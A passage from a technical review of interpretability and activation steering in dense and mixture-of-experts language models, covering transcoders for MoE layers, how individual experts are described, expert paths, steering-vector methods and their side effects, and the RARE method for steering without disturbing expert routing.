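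Other evidence is mixed. Herbst and colleagues cite toy models in which superposition fell as routing became sparser. In the word-pair test, the best routed neuron in Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched the pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with 0.0% and 0.6% for the dense models. But there were also more neurons to choose from, with about 90,000 routed neurons in each of its layers compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Cammarata finds dense and MoE models roughly similar.

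Some researchers design models to have interpretable neurons from the start. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained small dense transformers on chess games and measured how well the best single neuron detected each property of the board. A layer with 16 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions scored 0.53, and an ordinary layer with an SAE attached scored 0.45 at a similar total size. However, the best detector was chosen from 8,192 neurons in the wide layer and from only 4,096 features in the SAE. The paper's MoE-X design gets width from its many experts. It uses ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons, which it estimates from statistics of their weights. Yang and colleagues report better perplexity than GPT-2 and neurons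 more interpretable than SAE features. Lasy and colleagues object that this approach needs more experts than is compute-efficient to train, or more than strong open MoE models typically have.

### Dictionaries for MoE layers

An SAE on the residual stream works the same way in an MoE model as in a dense one. A transcoder for an MoE layer is harder to justify, because the layer already has about as many neurons as a typical transcoder has features. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the example of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose layers each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert, with 512 neurons per expert. That makes 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 units if each sign counts separately. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, so if it learned perfectly, it would just reproduce the neurons.

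They trained transcoders on layer 26 to see how close this came to happening. When training started from random weights, 15.8% of the features matched a neuron, and these covered 25.6% of the layer's neurons. When each feature's input direction was initialized to a neuron's input direction, 30.7% of the features matched, covering 44.0% of the neurons. The transcoder that started from random weights mostly captured neurons that fire often.

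The neurons may be missing because imitating a layer is hard, so their absence doesn't show that the layer computes something its neurons fail to describe. In a related experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a feed-forward layer to imitate a Gemma 3 4B layer of the same architecture and width, and only 72.6% of the original neurons reappeared. An MoE layer is probably even harder to imitate, because a routed neuron contributes only if its own input condition holds and the router selects its expert, whereas a transcoder feature has to express both conditions with a single direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for MoE models.

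In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each expert its own small dictionary and used it only when the router selected that expert, so they did not have to learn the routing. At one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the dictionary for each of the 128 experts had 512 features, of which up to four could be active. They compared this with three other ways of assigning dictionaries, and trained both an SAE, which reconstructs each expert's output, and a transcoder, which predicts that output from the layer's input. The table gives the share of variance explained.

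| Dictionaries | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank in the router's selection, same total number of features | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, same number of features to choose from per token | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| One per expert, reassigned at random for each text | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert ran clearly helps. Part of the advantage is built in, because an expert with 704 neurons can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert already narrows down where its output can be. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how large that part is, or tested whether people can interpret the features and whether the model still works when the reconstructions replace the real outputs. They suggest a baseline that takes little compute, keeping each expert's own four strongest neurons, but did not run it.

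### Whether an expert has one job

Describing whole experts would take far less work than describing neurons, since OLMoE has only 1,024 experts. It would also make sense if a few experts accounted for most of the computation on any one token. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for this when they traced the neurons behind Gemma 4's predictions on 23 short prompts. In each layer, one or two experts accounted for more than half of the routed experts' influence. In most layers, however, the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the routed experts together, so describing only the routed experts would leave out a large part of the computation.

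Herbst and colleagues used a language model to describe every expert in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They based each description on texts in which the expert added an especially long vector to the residual stream, and on the tokens that this vector promoted. The descriptions are often very narrow. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes rules from role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3 handles the provinces and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

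To check a description, they gave another model ten texts where the expert was highly active and ten where other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. They also wrote new prompts from the descriptions and measured how much the expert raised the logit of the expected token. For an expert that completes idioms, for example, the prompt might contain "the elephant in the room", with "room" as the expected token. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any running expert that raises the logit makes the top eight.

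A second argument that experts perform narrow tasks is also weaker than it looks. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they took as evidence of fine-grained specialisation. But their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can never increase when clusters are merged, so the finest grouping would tend to score highest even if the experts were broad specialists.

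Lasy and colleagues reject the idea that an expert has a single theme. As noted earlier, they sorted SAE features into about 50 groups by meaning, and an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into about 11 of them. This suggests that experts have several themes, but the count depends on how fine the groups are, and a purely medical expert might well have features in several. Their individual examples are more persuasive, such as an expert that is active on both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

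They offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition among neurons. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so when a batch covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose training batches had 4 million tokens and presumably covered many subjects.

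Their method, RouterInterp, includes the mixture in the description of each expert. It selects the 45 SAE features that most affect whether the router chooses an expert, collects texts where each feature is active, both when the expert is chosen and when it isn't, and asks a language model to summarise the pattern. Lasy and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving another model 100 texts, 15 of which contained tokens routed to the expert, and having it predict which ones did. The table gives average F1 scores.

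| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues originally got scores above 0.8 on an easier test with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, where always answering "yes" scores 0.67.

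The two tests also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when it adds most to the residual stream, while Lasy and colleagues predict when the router selects it at all. Both descriptions could be right, because an expert could receive a dozen kinds of token and add much to the stream for only one of them. Ablating the expert separately on the texts for each theme would show for which themes it affects the output. The broader description, based on routing, is the safer guide to the side effects of removing an expert, although even RouterInterp leaves much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of its positive predictions were correct.

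### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are polysemantic and propose the expert path as the unit of meaning. Each layer sorts tokens only coarsely, but if successive layers use different criteria, the whole sequence of experts can be specific. They traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the paths differed visibly between colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list and colons in clock times.

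They then ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded the top-ranked expert in each layer from 8 to 16. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

To find where this structure comes from, Ye and colleagues returned to the router-visible and router-blind parts of the hidden state. Using one part at a time, they sorted the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. They sampled ten tokens from each group and counted the distinct ones.

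| Part of the hidden state | Different tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Router-visible | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |
| Router-blind | 1.1 |

An automated grader rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. The router-blind groups were mostly repetitions of one token, while the visible groups contained different tokens with a similar function.

This comparison is between parts of the hidden state, so it doesn't show that paths are more monosemantic than single experts. To test that, the same grader would have to rate groups of tokens that share one expert in one layer. The comparison also needs a control for the number of dimensions. The visible part has at most 32 of gpt-oss-20b's 2,880 dimensions, and clustering on any 32 dimensions might group tokens less by their identity. Repeating the analysis with random 32-dimensional projections would test this. Ye and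 colleagues chose layers 8 to 16 because the visible part carries the least information about token identity there, so the contrast may be smaller in other layers.

Such long paths should also produce narrow groups of tokens. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one are likely to be similar in some way. But a single concept can be scattered over many paths, since a different expert in just one of the nine layers puts a token in another group. The paths also leave out the three other experts that gpt-oss-20b runs in each layer.

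Paths can therefore be used to sort tokens by function without training a dictionary, but these results are correlational. To show that a path produces a behaviour, researchers would need to force tokens along it and measure the output.

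## Steering dense models with vectors and neurons

Even an accurate description of a neuron may not predict how the model will behave when an experimenter pushes the residual stream along that neuron's output vector. Steering tests whether it does, and can also change a model's tone or truthfulness without retraining. Most steering research uses dense models, and steering vectors often fail even there, so a vector's failure in an MoE model is not necessarily caused by routing.

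### The procedure

Suppose the aim is to make a model write more cheerfully.

1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is cheerful (p⁺) and the other gloomy (p⁻).
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream x at one layer L and one token position.
3. Subtract the gloomy activation from the cheerful one in each pair, and average over the n pairs: v = (1/n) Σᵢ [x_L(pᵢ⁺) − x_L(pᵢ⁻)]
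4. Replace x_L with x_L + λv while the model generates text, where λ sets the strength.
5. Try several values of λ, including zero and negative ones. At each value, measure both the cheerfulness of the text and some ability that the vector should leave alone.

Each difference contains the intended contrast plus whatever else differs between the two prompts. Averaging shrinks accidental differences, but not systematic ones. If every cheerful prompt is also longer than its counterpart, v will encode length as well as mood.

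### Activation addition

The simplest version uses a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) padded the prompts "Love" and "Hate" to the same number of tokens, then subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream at the start of the user's prompt, a method they called activation addition.

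In one test, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier assigned to the target sentiment and the perplexity of the text, measured with another model, both before and after steering.

| | Target sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% → 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
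| Llama 3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7% → 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8% → 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |

Steering worked in all four cases, but the text became less fluent. Some of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable, because praise is an unlikely continuation of a hostile review. Prompting OPT for the opposite sentiment raised perplexity above 50 and made positive continuations of negative reviews rarer than with no intervention.

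Turner and colleagues also report that steering had a negligible effect on general knowledge. They tested this with a vector for weddings, on prompts where the model only had to predict a fact. The result doesn't show whether the sentiment vectors affected the model's knowledge.

### Contrastive activation addition

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, "A" or "B", one of which matches the behaviour. The method takes the difference between their activations at the answer letter and adds the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt.

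The tests covered seven behaviours, with 50 new questions for each. For hallucination, the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.54 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.42. With a system prompt that encouraged hallucination, the average was 0.52 without the vector and 0.87 with the vector added.

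Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, was an exception. Its multiple-choice score was 0.63 without steering, and it fell to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. In free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, however, adding a sycophancy vector raised GPT-4's rating of the behaviour from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale. Multiple-choice scores can therefore fail to predict how a vector changes written text.

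### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tried several ways of finding and applying a direction. Their "reading vector" is the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, the direction along which those differences vary most. They computed a separate "contrast vector" for each input by running it with an instruction to answer truthfully, then with one to answer untruthfully, and taking the difference between the two activations. Since an edit in one layer changes the activations in the next, they edited the layers in order and recomputed the contrast vector at each one.

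On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 31.0% of the time without steering, 34.1% with the reading vector and 47.9% with the contrast vector. The contrast vector needs more than three times as much compute during use. Most of the gain came from tailoring the vector to each question rather than using a fixed one.

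Besides adding v to an activation x, Zou and colleagues describe two other operations:

x′ = x + sign(x · v) v

x′ = x − (x · v / ‖v‖²) v

The first makes the activation's component along v larger while keeping its sign. The second removes that component, which is a form of ablation.

They also found that a direction can classify activations well but be of little use for steering. Of the directions they tested for tracking how desirable a situation is, the one from logistic regression classified new examples best, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed the model's text. The mean difference did best overall across their tests.

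For example, suppose a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second alone, while both coordinates contain the same random noise. A classifier does best with the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept leaves unchanged. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that the probe's direction will steer.

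### Choosing the layer, the positions and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them on held-out prompts. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector in GPT-2 XL already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model. The vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then.

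Using a fixed multiplier in such a sweep makes it hard to separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the vector's relative strength, because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, and they acknowledge that other strengths might suit other layers. A fairer sweep would tune the strength at each layer before comparing layers.

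The choice of positions affects the total amount of steering. Turner and colleagues edited activations only at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues edited them at every generated token. When every generated token is edited, attention heads in later layers also read from the earlier edited positions, so the effect can build up over a long answer. The same λ can therefore be mild in one set-up and excessive in another. Panickssery and colleagues think that editing fewer, better-chosen positions might give a stronger effect for the same loss of quality.

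Strength is easiest to compare between experiments as a fraction α of the stream's own length. If v is at right angles to the stream, the steered stream is √(1 + α²) times as long as before. The normalisation before the next sublayer removes this extra length, which shrinks everything the stream already contained:

| α | Original content that remains after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
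| 1.25 | 62% |

A strong vector therefore also weakens the prompt's influence on the output. The text usually becomes repetitive, drifts off the subject and finally turns into nonsense. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers for this reason, after evaluations by both GPT-4 and human readers showed that the text was getting worse.

Some researchers blame the change in length that adding a vector causes. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes an alternative that rotates the activation towards the vector without changing its length. If adding and rotating reach the same direction, they have the same effect on the sublayer immediately after the edit, because normalisation discards length. Their effects differ further on because addition leaves a longer stream, so each later update turns it less. The paper also points out that earlier studies of rotation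 never properly tested whether keeping the exact length is what improves steering.

### Measuring side effects

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering on 570 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and concluded that it had little effect on general ability. But subtracting the hallucination vector, as one would to make the model more truthful, lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.5, and the model lost almost half of its margin over guessing.

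In October 2024, Anthropic reported a more reassuring result from steering Claude 3 Sonnet, whose architecture it hasn't published, with 29 features from a sparse autoencoder. For all 29, steering at strengths between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's scale did not significantly lower MMLU accuracy. Anthropic called this range the "sweet spot".

Multiple-choice tests are convenient, but they only require the model to produce one token. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters in November 2026 and found that such benchmarks can miss the damage to written answers. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* recommends using small versions of popular benchmarks together with the model's perplexity on high-quality text. Counting repeated phrases in the steered output also helps, because looping text is very predictable and the perplexity of the output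 itself can be misleadingly low.

### Steering with a neuron

An experimenter can steer with a neuron of activation a and output vector w in several ways. Multiplying the activation by s adds (s − 1)aw. Clamping it to a value A adds (A − a)w. The experimenter can also ignore the activation and add cw directly, which treats w as an ordinary steering vector. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0.1 on one token and 3 on another:

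| Intervention | Added on the first token | Added on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Double the activation | 0.1w | 3w |
| Clamp the activation to 3 | 2.9w | nothing |
| Add 3w | 3w | 3w |

Doubling a neuron's activation has almost no effect unless the neuron is already active. Introducing a style that the prompt gives no reason for therefore requires clamping the neuron, which has the largest effect where its activation was low, or adding its output vector.

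The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. It does this only through negative activations, so it writes −w, and adding w would make "John" less likely. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, which is a reason to look at what a neuron writes before steering with it.

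In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open-weight models using the texts that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of the concepts that its output vector promotes. The output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

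The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But they require no contrasting prompts or training, although someone has to generate the descriptions first. An experimenter could try a neuron before building a vector, then use it as a baseline for the vector.

A neuron's output vector may also work outside its own layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This agrees with how well the layer-13 vector in Llama 2 transferred.

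The *Neuron Persona Library* tried this kind of steering on each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a dense model. It added each neuron's output vector alone, once with each sign, and asked the model "Who are you?". The strength started at 1.25 times the typical length of the stream and was lowered in steps, down to 0.5 times, whenever the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when steered with one neuron in layer 7.

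These pushes are probably far larger than anything a single neuron contributes in normal use, so they show what the direction can do rather than what the neuron normally does. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control, since they might produce odd characters too. Each case took 2.1 attempts on average, so a push of 1.25 times the stream's length is often too large.

They also report that under strong steering, about a third of replies changed when only the composition of the batch changed. A dense model has no experts to swap, so routing can't explain this. Rounding differences alone can cause it when a strong vector has left several next tokens almost equally likely. An experimenter who sees the same instability in an MoE model should run the comparison on a dense model before attributing the instability to the routers.

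### Steering built into the weights

A change to the weights can have the same effect as a vector whose strength depends on the context. Take a feed-forward layer's output matrix W and its neuron activations a, and add the product of a direction d and a second vector s:

W′ = W + dsᵀ, so W′a = Wa + (s · a)d

The layer now adds d to the residual stream, scaled by how well its activations match s. ROME's edit of a single fact has this form.

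*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW et al., 2026) found the same structure in a widely discussed experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved Qwen3.5-0.8B's performance in mathematics by writing a short program that edited the model's weights. Qwen often got stuck in loops, so Astra generated short texts with and without repetition, built a direction from the difference and used it to edit the output matrices. ZhiW and colleagues showed that this edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activations. They improved the result further by training the vector that sets the strength.

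The direction worked substantially better when built from Astra's short synthetic texts than from Qwen's real answers. This may be because the real answers differed in too many other ways, in which case a clean contrast matters more than a realistic one.

### Effects that vary between inputs

A steering vector can work on some inputs and backfire on others, which its average effect may not show. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in two dense chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. They used the contrastive method on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's opinions and personality.

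For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. The slope of a line fitted to these values is the question's "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Reporting only the average slope would hide this. For example, if 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which suggests that the vector works, even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on the second group.

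Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour. Some datasets were easier to steer when the answer matching the behaviour was "A", others when it was "B", and many were easier when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in the training pairs, so balancing doesn't prevent these biases. The biases explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

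They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were steerable without these instructions mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the steering effects were weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between settings where the unsteered model behaved differently, although this relationship was weak. This is a problem for using vectors to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

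Mostly the same datasets were steerable in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A failure is therefore often due more to the behaviour and the prompts than to the model. Experiments that test a vector in an MoE model should also run the same dataset through a dense model, because the behaviour may be hard to steer in both.

It's possible to spot some bad vectors before generating any text. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. Suppose the differences all have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of ρ with one another. Their mean then has a length of about

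√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 200 pairs, the mean vector has a length of 0.71 if the average similarity ρ is 0.5, and random leftovers make up 7% of that length. If ρ is 0.02, the mean has a length of 0.16, and the leftovers make up 44% of it. Scaling both vectors to a standard length, as Panickssery and colleagues did for their behaviours, would hide this difference, so the original length and the average similarity are worth reporting.

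### One vector, four behaviours

Using λ to control the strength of a concept relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions in the residual stream correspond to concepts. One common version adds that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both claims in common language models.

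In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers for four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

This does not require routing. Suppose a later layer has three neurons whose outputs are zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. They reach their thresholds at steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the layer sums their outputs with weights of 1, −2 and 1. The total is zero up to a strength of 1, peaks at 2, and is zero again from 3 onwards. A second group of neurons with higher thresholds could respond only at greater strengths and produce a different output.

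One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a mean difference comes from activations that the model itself produced. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better than mean differences. The objection still has some force, because Wang and Veitch's experiments with attention heads showed that an optimised edit can achieve a lot in a place with no special role. Hewitt's results show that a model can respond in this way, but not that ordinary steering vectors often make it do so. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts.

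For experimenters, the result mainly means that measurements of a vector's effect on the target behaviour and its side effects apply only at the strengths tested. A vector that makes text slightly gloomier at λ = 1 may change it in some other way at λ = 3 instead of making it much gloomier. Experimenters also need to test the sum of two vectors, even if each works well separately.

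## Adding steering vectors to mixture-of-experts models

A steering vector changes the input to the experts in an MoE model, as it does in a dense layer, but it also changes the scores the routers use to choose experts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of dense-style steering on MoE models to this change in routing scores, and designed their method, RARE, to remove it. RARE steers well, but their published comparisons don't show how much of its success comes from removing the effect on routing.

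### How a steering vector moves the routers

Suppose an experimenter adds λv to the residual stream x just before an MoE layer. If zₙ is expert n's original logit, rₙ its row of the router matrix and γ the normalisation layer's learned scale, the new logit is

z′ₙ = [RMS(x) / RMS(x + λv)] × [zₙ + λ rₙ · (γ ⊙ v) / RMS(x)]

The last term raises or lowers the logit of expert n. It depends on the token only through the size of the stream, so a fixed vector favours the same experts on every token. If λ is very large, the original logits have little effect and every token goes to the same experts.

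For example, a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it makes the first factor 0.89. Suppose two experts with logits of 2.0 and 1.6 are the candidates for the last place, and the vector subtracts 0.3 from the first logit and adds 0.3 to the second before the factor is applied. The new logits are 1.52 and 1.70, so the second expert replaces the first.

The residual stream carries v to every later router, and v favours different experts at each one. The later routers also respond to the changes v causes in the outputs of attention heads and experts. Zhang and colleagues measured the total drift in Mixtral as the cosine distance between steered and unsteered router logits. It was 0.038 at layer 17 (an angle of about 16 degrees) and peaked at 0.119 at layer 27 (about 28 degrees). They added vectors at 20 of the 32 layers, so a vector at a single layer would probably cause less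 drift.

Cosine distance measures rerouting only indirectly. It changes when every logit rises by the same amount, even though this doesn't affect Mixtral's routing. Doubling all the logits makes the gate weights more uneven but leaves the cosine distance unchanged. A count of replaced experts would be easier to interpret.

### How RARE works

RARE starts from two sets of examples, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing its opposite. The method has four steps.

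1. Record h, the router's input, for every example at every layer.
2. Choose the layers where the average desired and undesired activations are least alike, and compute a vector u for each of them.
3. Remove the part of u that the layer's router can read, and add the rest to h.
4. At selected layers, undo any change in the router's logits that earlier edits have caused.

RARE edits far more layers than contrastive activation addition, which edits one. Zhang and colleagues edited 16 of 27 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 30 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b.

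They compared five ways of computing u. In the table, Δμ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the desired and undesired examples. The last column shows the result of each formula for two-dimensional activations with Δμ = (1, 1). The undesired examples have a variance of 1 in both coordinates, and the desired ones have variances of 1 and 9.

| Estimator | Vector before its strength multiplier | In the example |
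|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Δμ | (1, 1) |
| Probe | Direction at right angles to a linear classifier's boundary, as long as the distance from the boundary to the nearest desired example | Mainly the first coordinate |
| Low rank | The part of Δμ in the top principal components of all examples | (0.07, 1.06) with one component |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | S⁻¹Δμ, where S is the pooled covariance within the two sets | (1, 0.2) |
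| AffineGaussian | Σ₊^½ Σ₋^−½ Δμ, rescaled to the length of Δμ | (0.45, 1.34) |

LDA reduces the second coordinate because it is noisy, while AffineGaussian increases it because the desired examples vary more along it than the undesired ones do. In practice, both methods add a small constant to the variances, since a few hundred examples can't determine a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions.

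Step 3 uses the same projection as Ye and colleagues. With P as the projection onto the router-visible subspace, the edited input is

h′ = h + (I − P)u

Step 4 takes h⁰, the router's input in an unedited run on the same tokens, and replaces the current input h′ with

h̃ = h⁰ + (I − P)(h′ − h⁰)

The router in the earlier worked example uses only the first two coordinates. If the clean input is (1, 0.5, 2) and earlier edits have changed it to (1.3, 0.2, 2.6), the correction gives (1, 0.5, 2.6). The logits, selected experts and gate weights are then identical to those of the clean run. In Mixtral, the full procedure reduced the cosine distance to below 0.00001 in 12 of the last 16 layers and to at most 0.004 in the others.

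Unlike fixed routing, the correction also resets the part of the experts' input that affects routing, so it removes some of the edit's content as well as its effect on the routes. It requires an unedited run on the same tokens, which roughly doubles the computation.

Zhang and colleagues define h, the vector RARE edits, as the router's input, which in these models is the normalised residual stream. Taken literally, RARE's edit reaches the residual stream only through the experts' outputs, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added directly to the stream and stays there.

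### Truthfulness and factual editing

Zhang and colleagues built truthfulness vectors from 200 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, and tested them on 200 others. The score is the share of questions where the model assigns the true answer a higher probability than every false one. They applied the vectors only during the first five tokens of the answer.

The factual editing experiment used 200 false statements from CounterFact. The prompt for each statement was reworded five ways, and each rewording was paired with both the original answer and the new one. Efficacy is the share of cases where the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original. Preservation is the share where it still gives the original answer the higher probability for a neighbouring fact.

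The table gives percentages averaged over DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral, Phi-3.5-MoE, Phi-mini-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. The last five rows all include RARE's projection and correction.

| | Truthfulness | Editing efficacy | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| Representation engineering | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| Mean difference | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| Probe | 51.5 | 87.3 | 24.9 |
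| Low rank | 43.8 | 72.9 | 10.8 |
| LDA | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| AffineGaussian | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

AffineGaussian improved truthfulness by 12.5 to 23.5 points on every model. Some of this gain could come from wording, because the true answers in TruthfulQA may share a cautious style that the vector captures.

The editing result is much less useful than its efficacy suggests. After steering with AffineGaussian, the model also preferred the new answer for 77% of neighbouring facts, where that answer was wrong. The vector seems mostly to promote the new answer regardless of the subject, as one would expect when the paired examples differ only in the answer. ROME, by contrast, lowered the corresponding score for neighbouring facts in GPT-2 XL by less than three points. LDA preserved more neighbouring facts than AffineGaussian with almost the same efficacy, but it still lost more than half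 of them.

### Whether protecting the routes explains the gain

Comparing RARE with representation engineering doesn't resolve this, because the two methods differ in more than routing. The baseline uses the first principal component of the differences between examples, which none of RARE's five estimators uses. In Zou and colleagues' original tests, such a vector raised a dense Llama 2 model's truthfulness score by only 3.1 points, so a gain of 1.2 points on MoE models needs no special explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, the baseline left editing efficacy unchanged and lowered preservation by only 2.5 points, which is also what would happen if the vector were too weak.

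The choice of estimator has a large effect even when the routes are protected. Of the 17.6 points that RARE gained on truthfulness, 12.1 came from replacing the mean difference with AffineGaussian. The other 5.5 points combine the gain from the mean difference itself with the gain from protecting the routes. Better estimators help elsewhere too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also uses covariance to build a single vector for one layer, and reports scores 75 to 151% higher than the mean difference on AxBench, a steering benchmark.

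Differences in steering strength also complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose the multipliers on a different task and describe no separate tuning for truthfulness or editing. They multiplied the mean difference by 3.5 and AffineGaussian by 1.75. Both vectors have the same length before scaling, so the mean difference was applied twice as strongly. It still did worse, but it might have done better with a different multiplier.

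Zhang and colleagues don't compare every estimator with and without protection. The appendix includes this comparison only for AffineGaussian, and it doesn't cover truthfulness or editing. Protection helped on all six models tested, which supports the argument. However, the unprotected vector used the same multiplier as the protected one, and Zhang and colleagues seem to have tuned that multiplier with protection in place. The test also added the projection and the later correction together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

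In a separate experiment on Mixtral, restoring the clean routes recovered much of the effect that ordinary steering methods had lost. However, the first version of *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering* (2026) reported that routing did not hinder dense-style steering in three MoE models.

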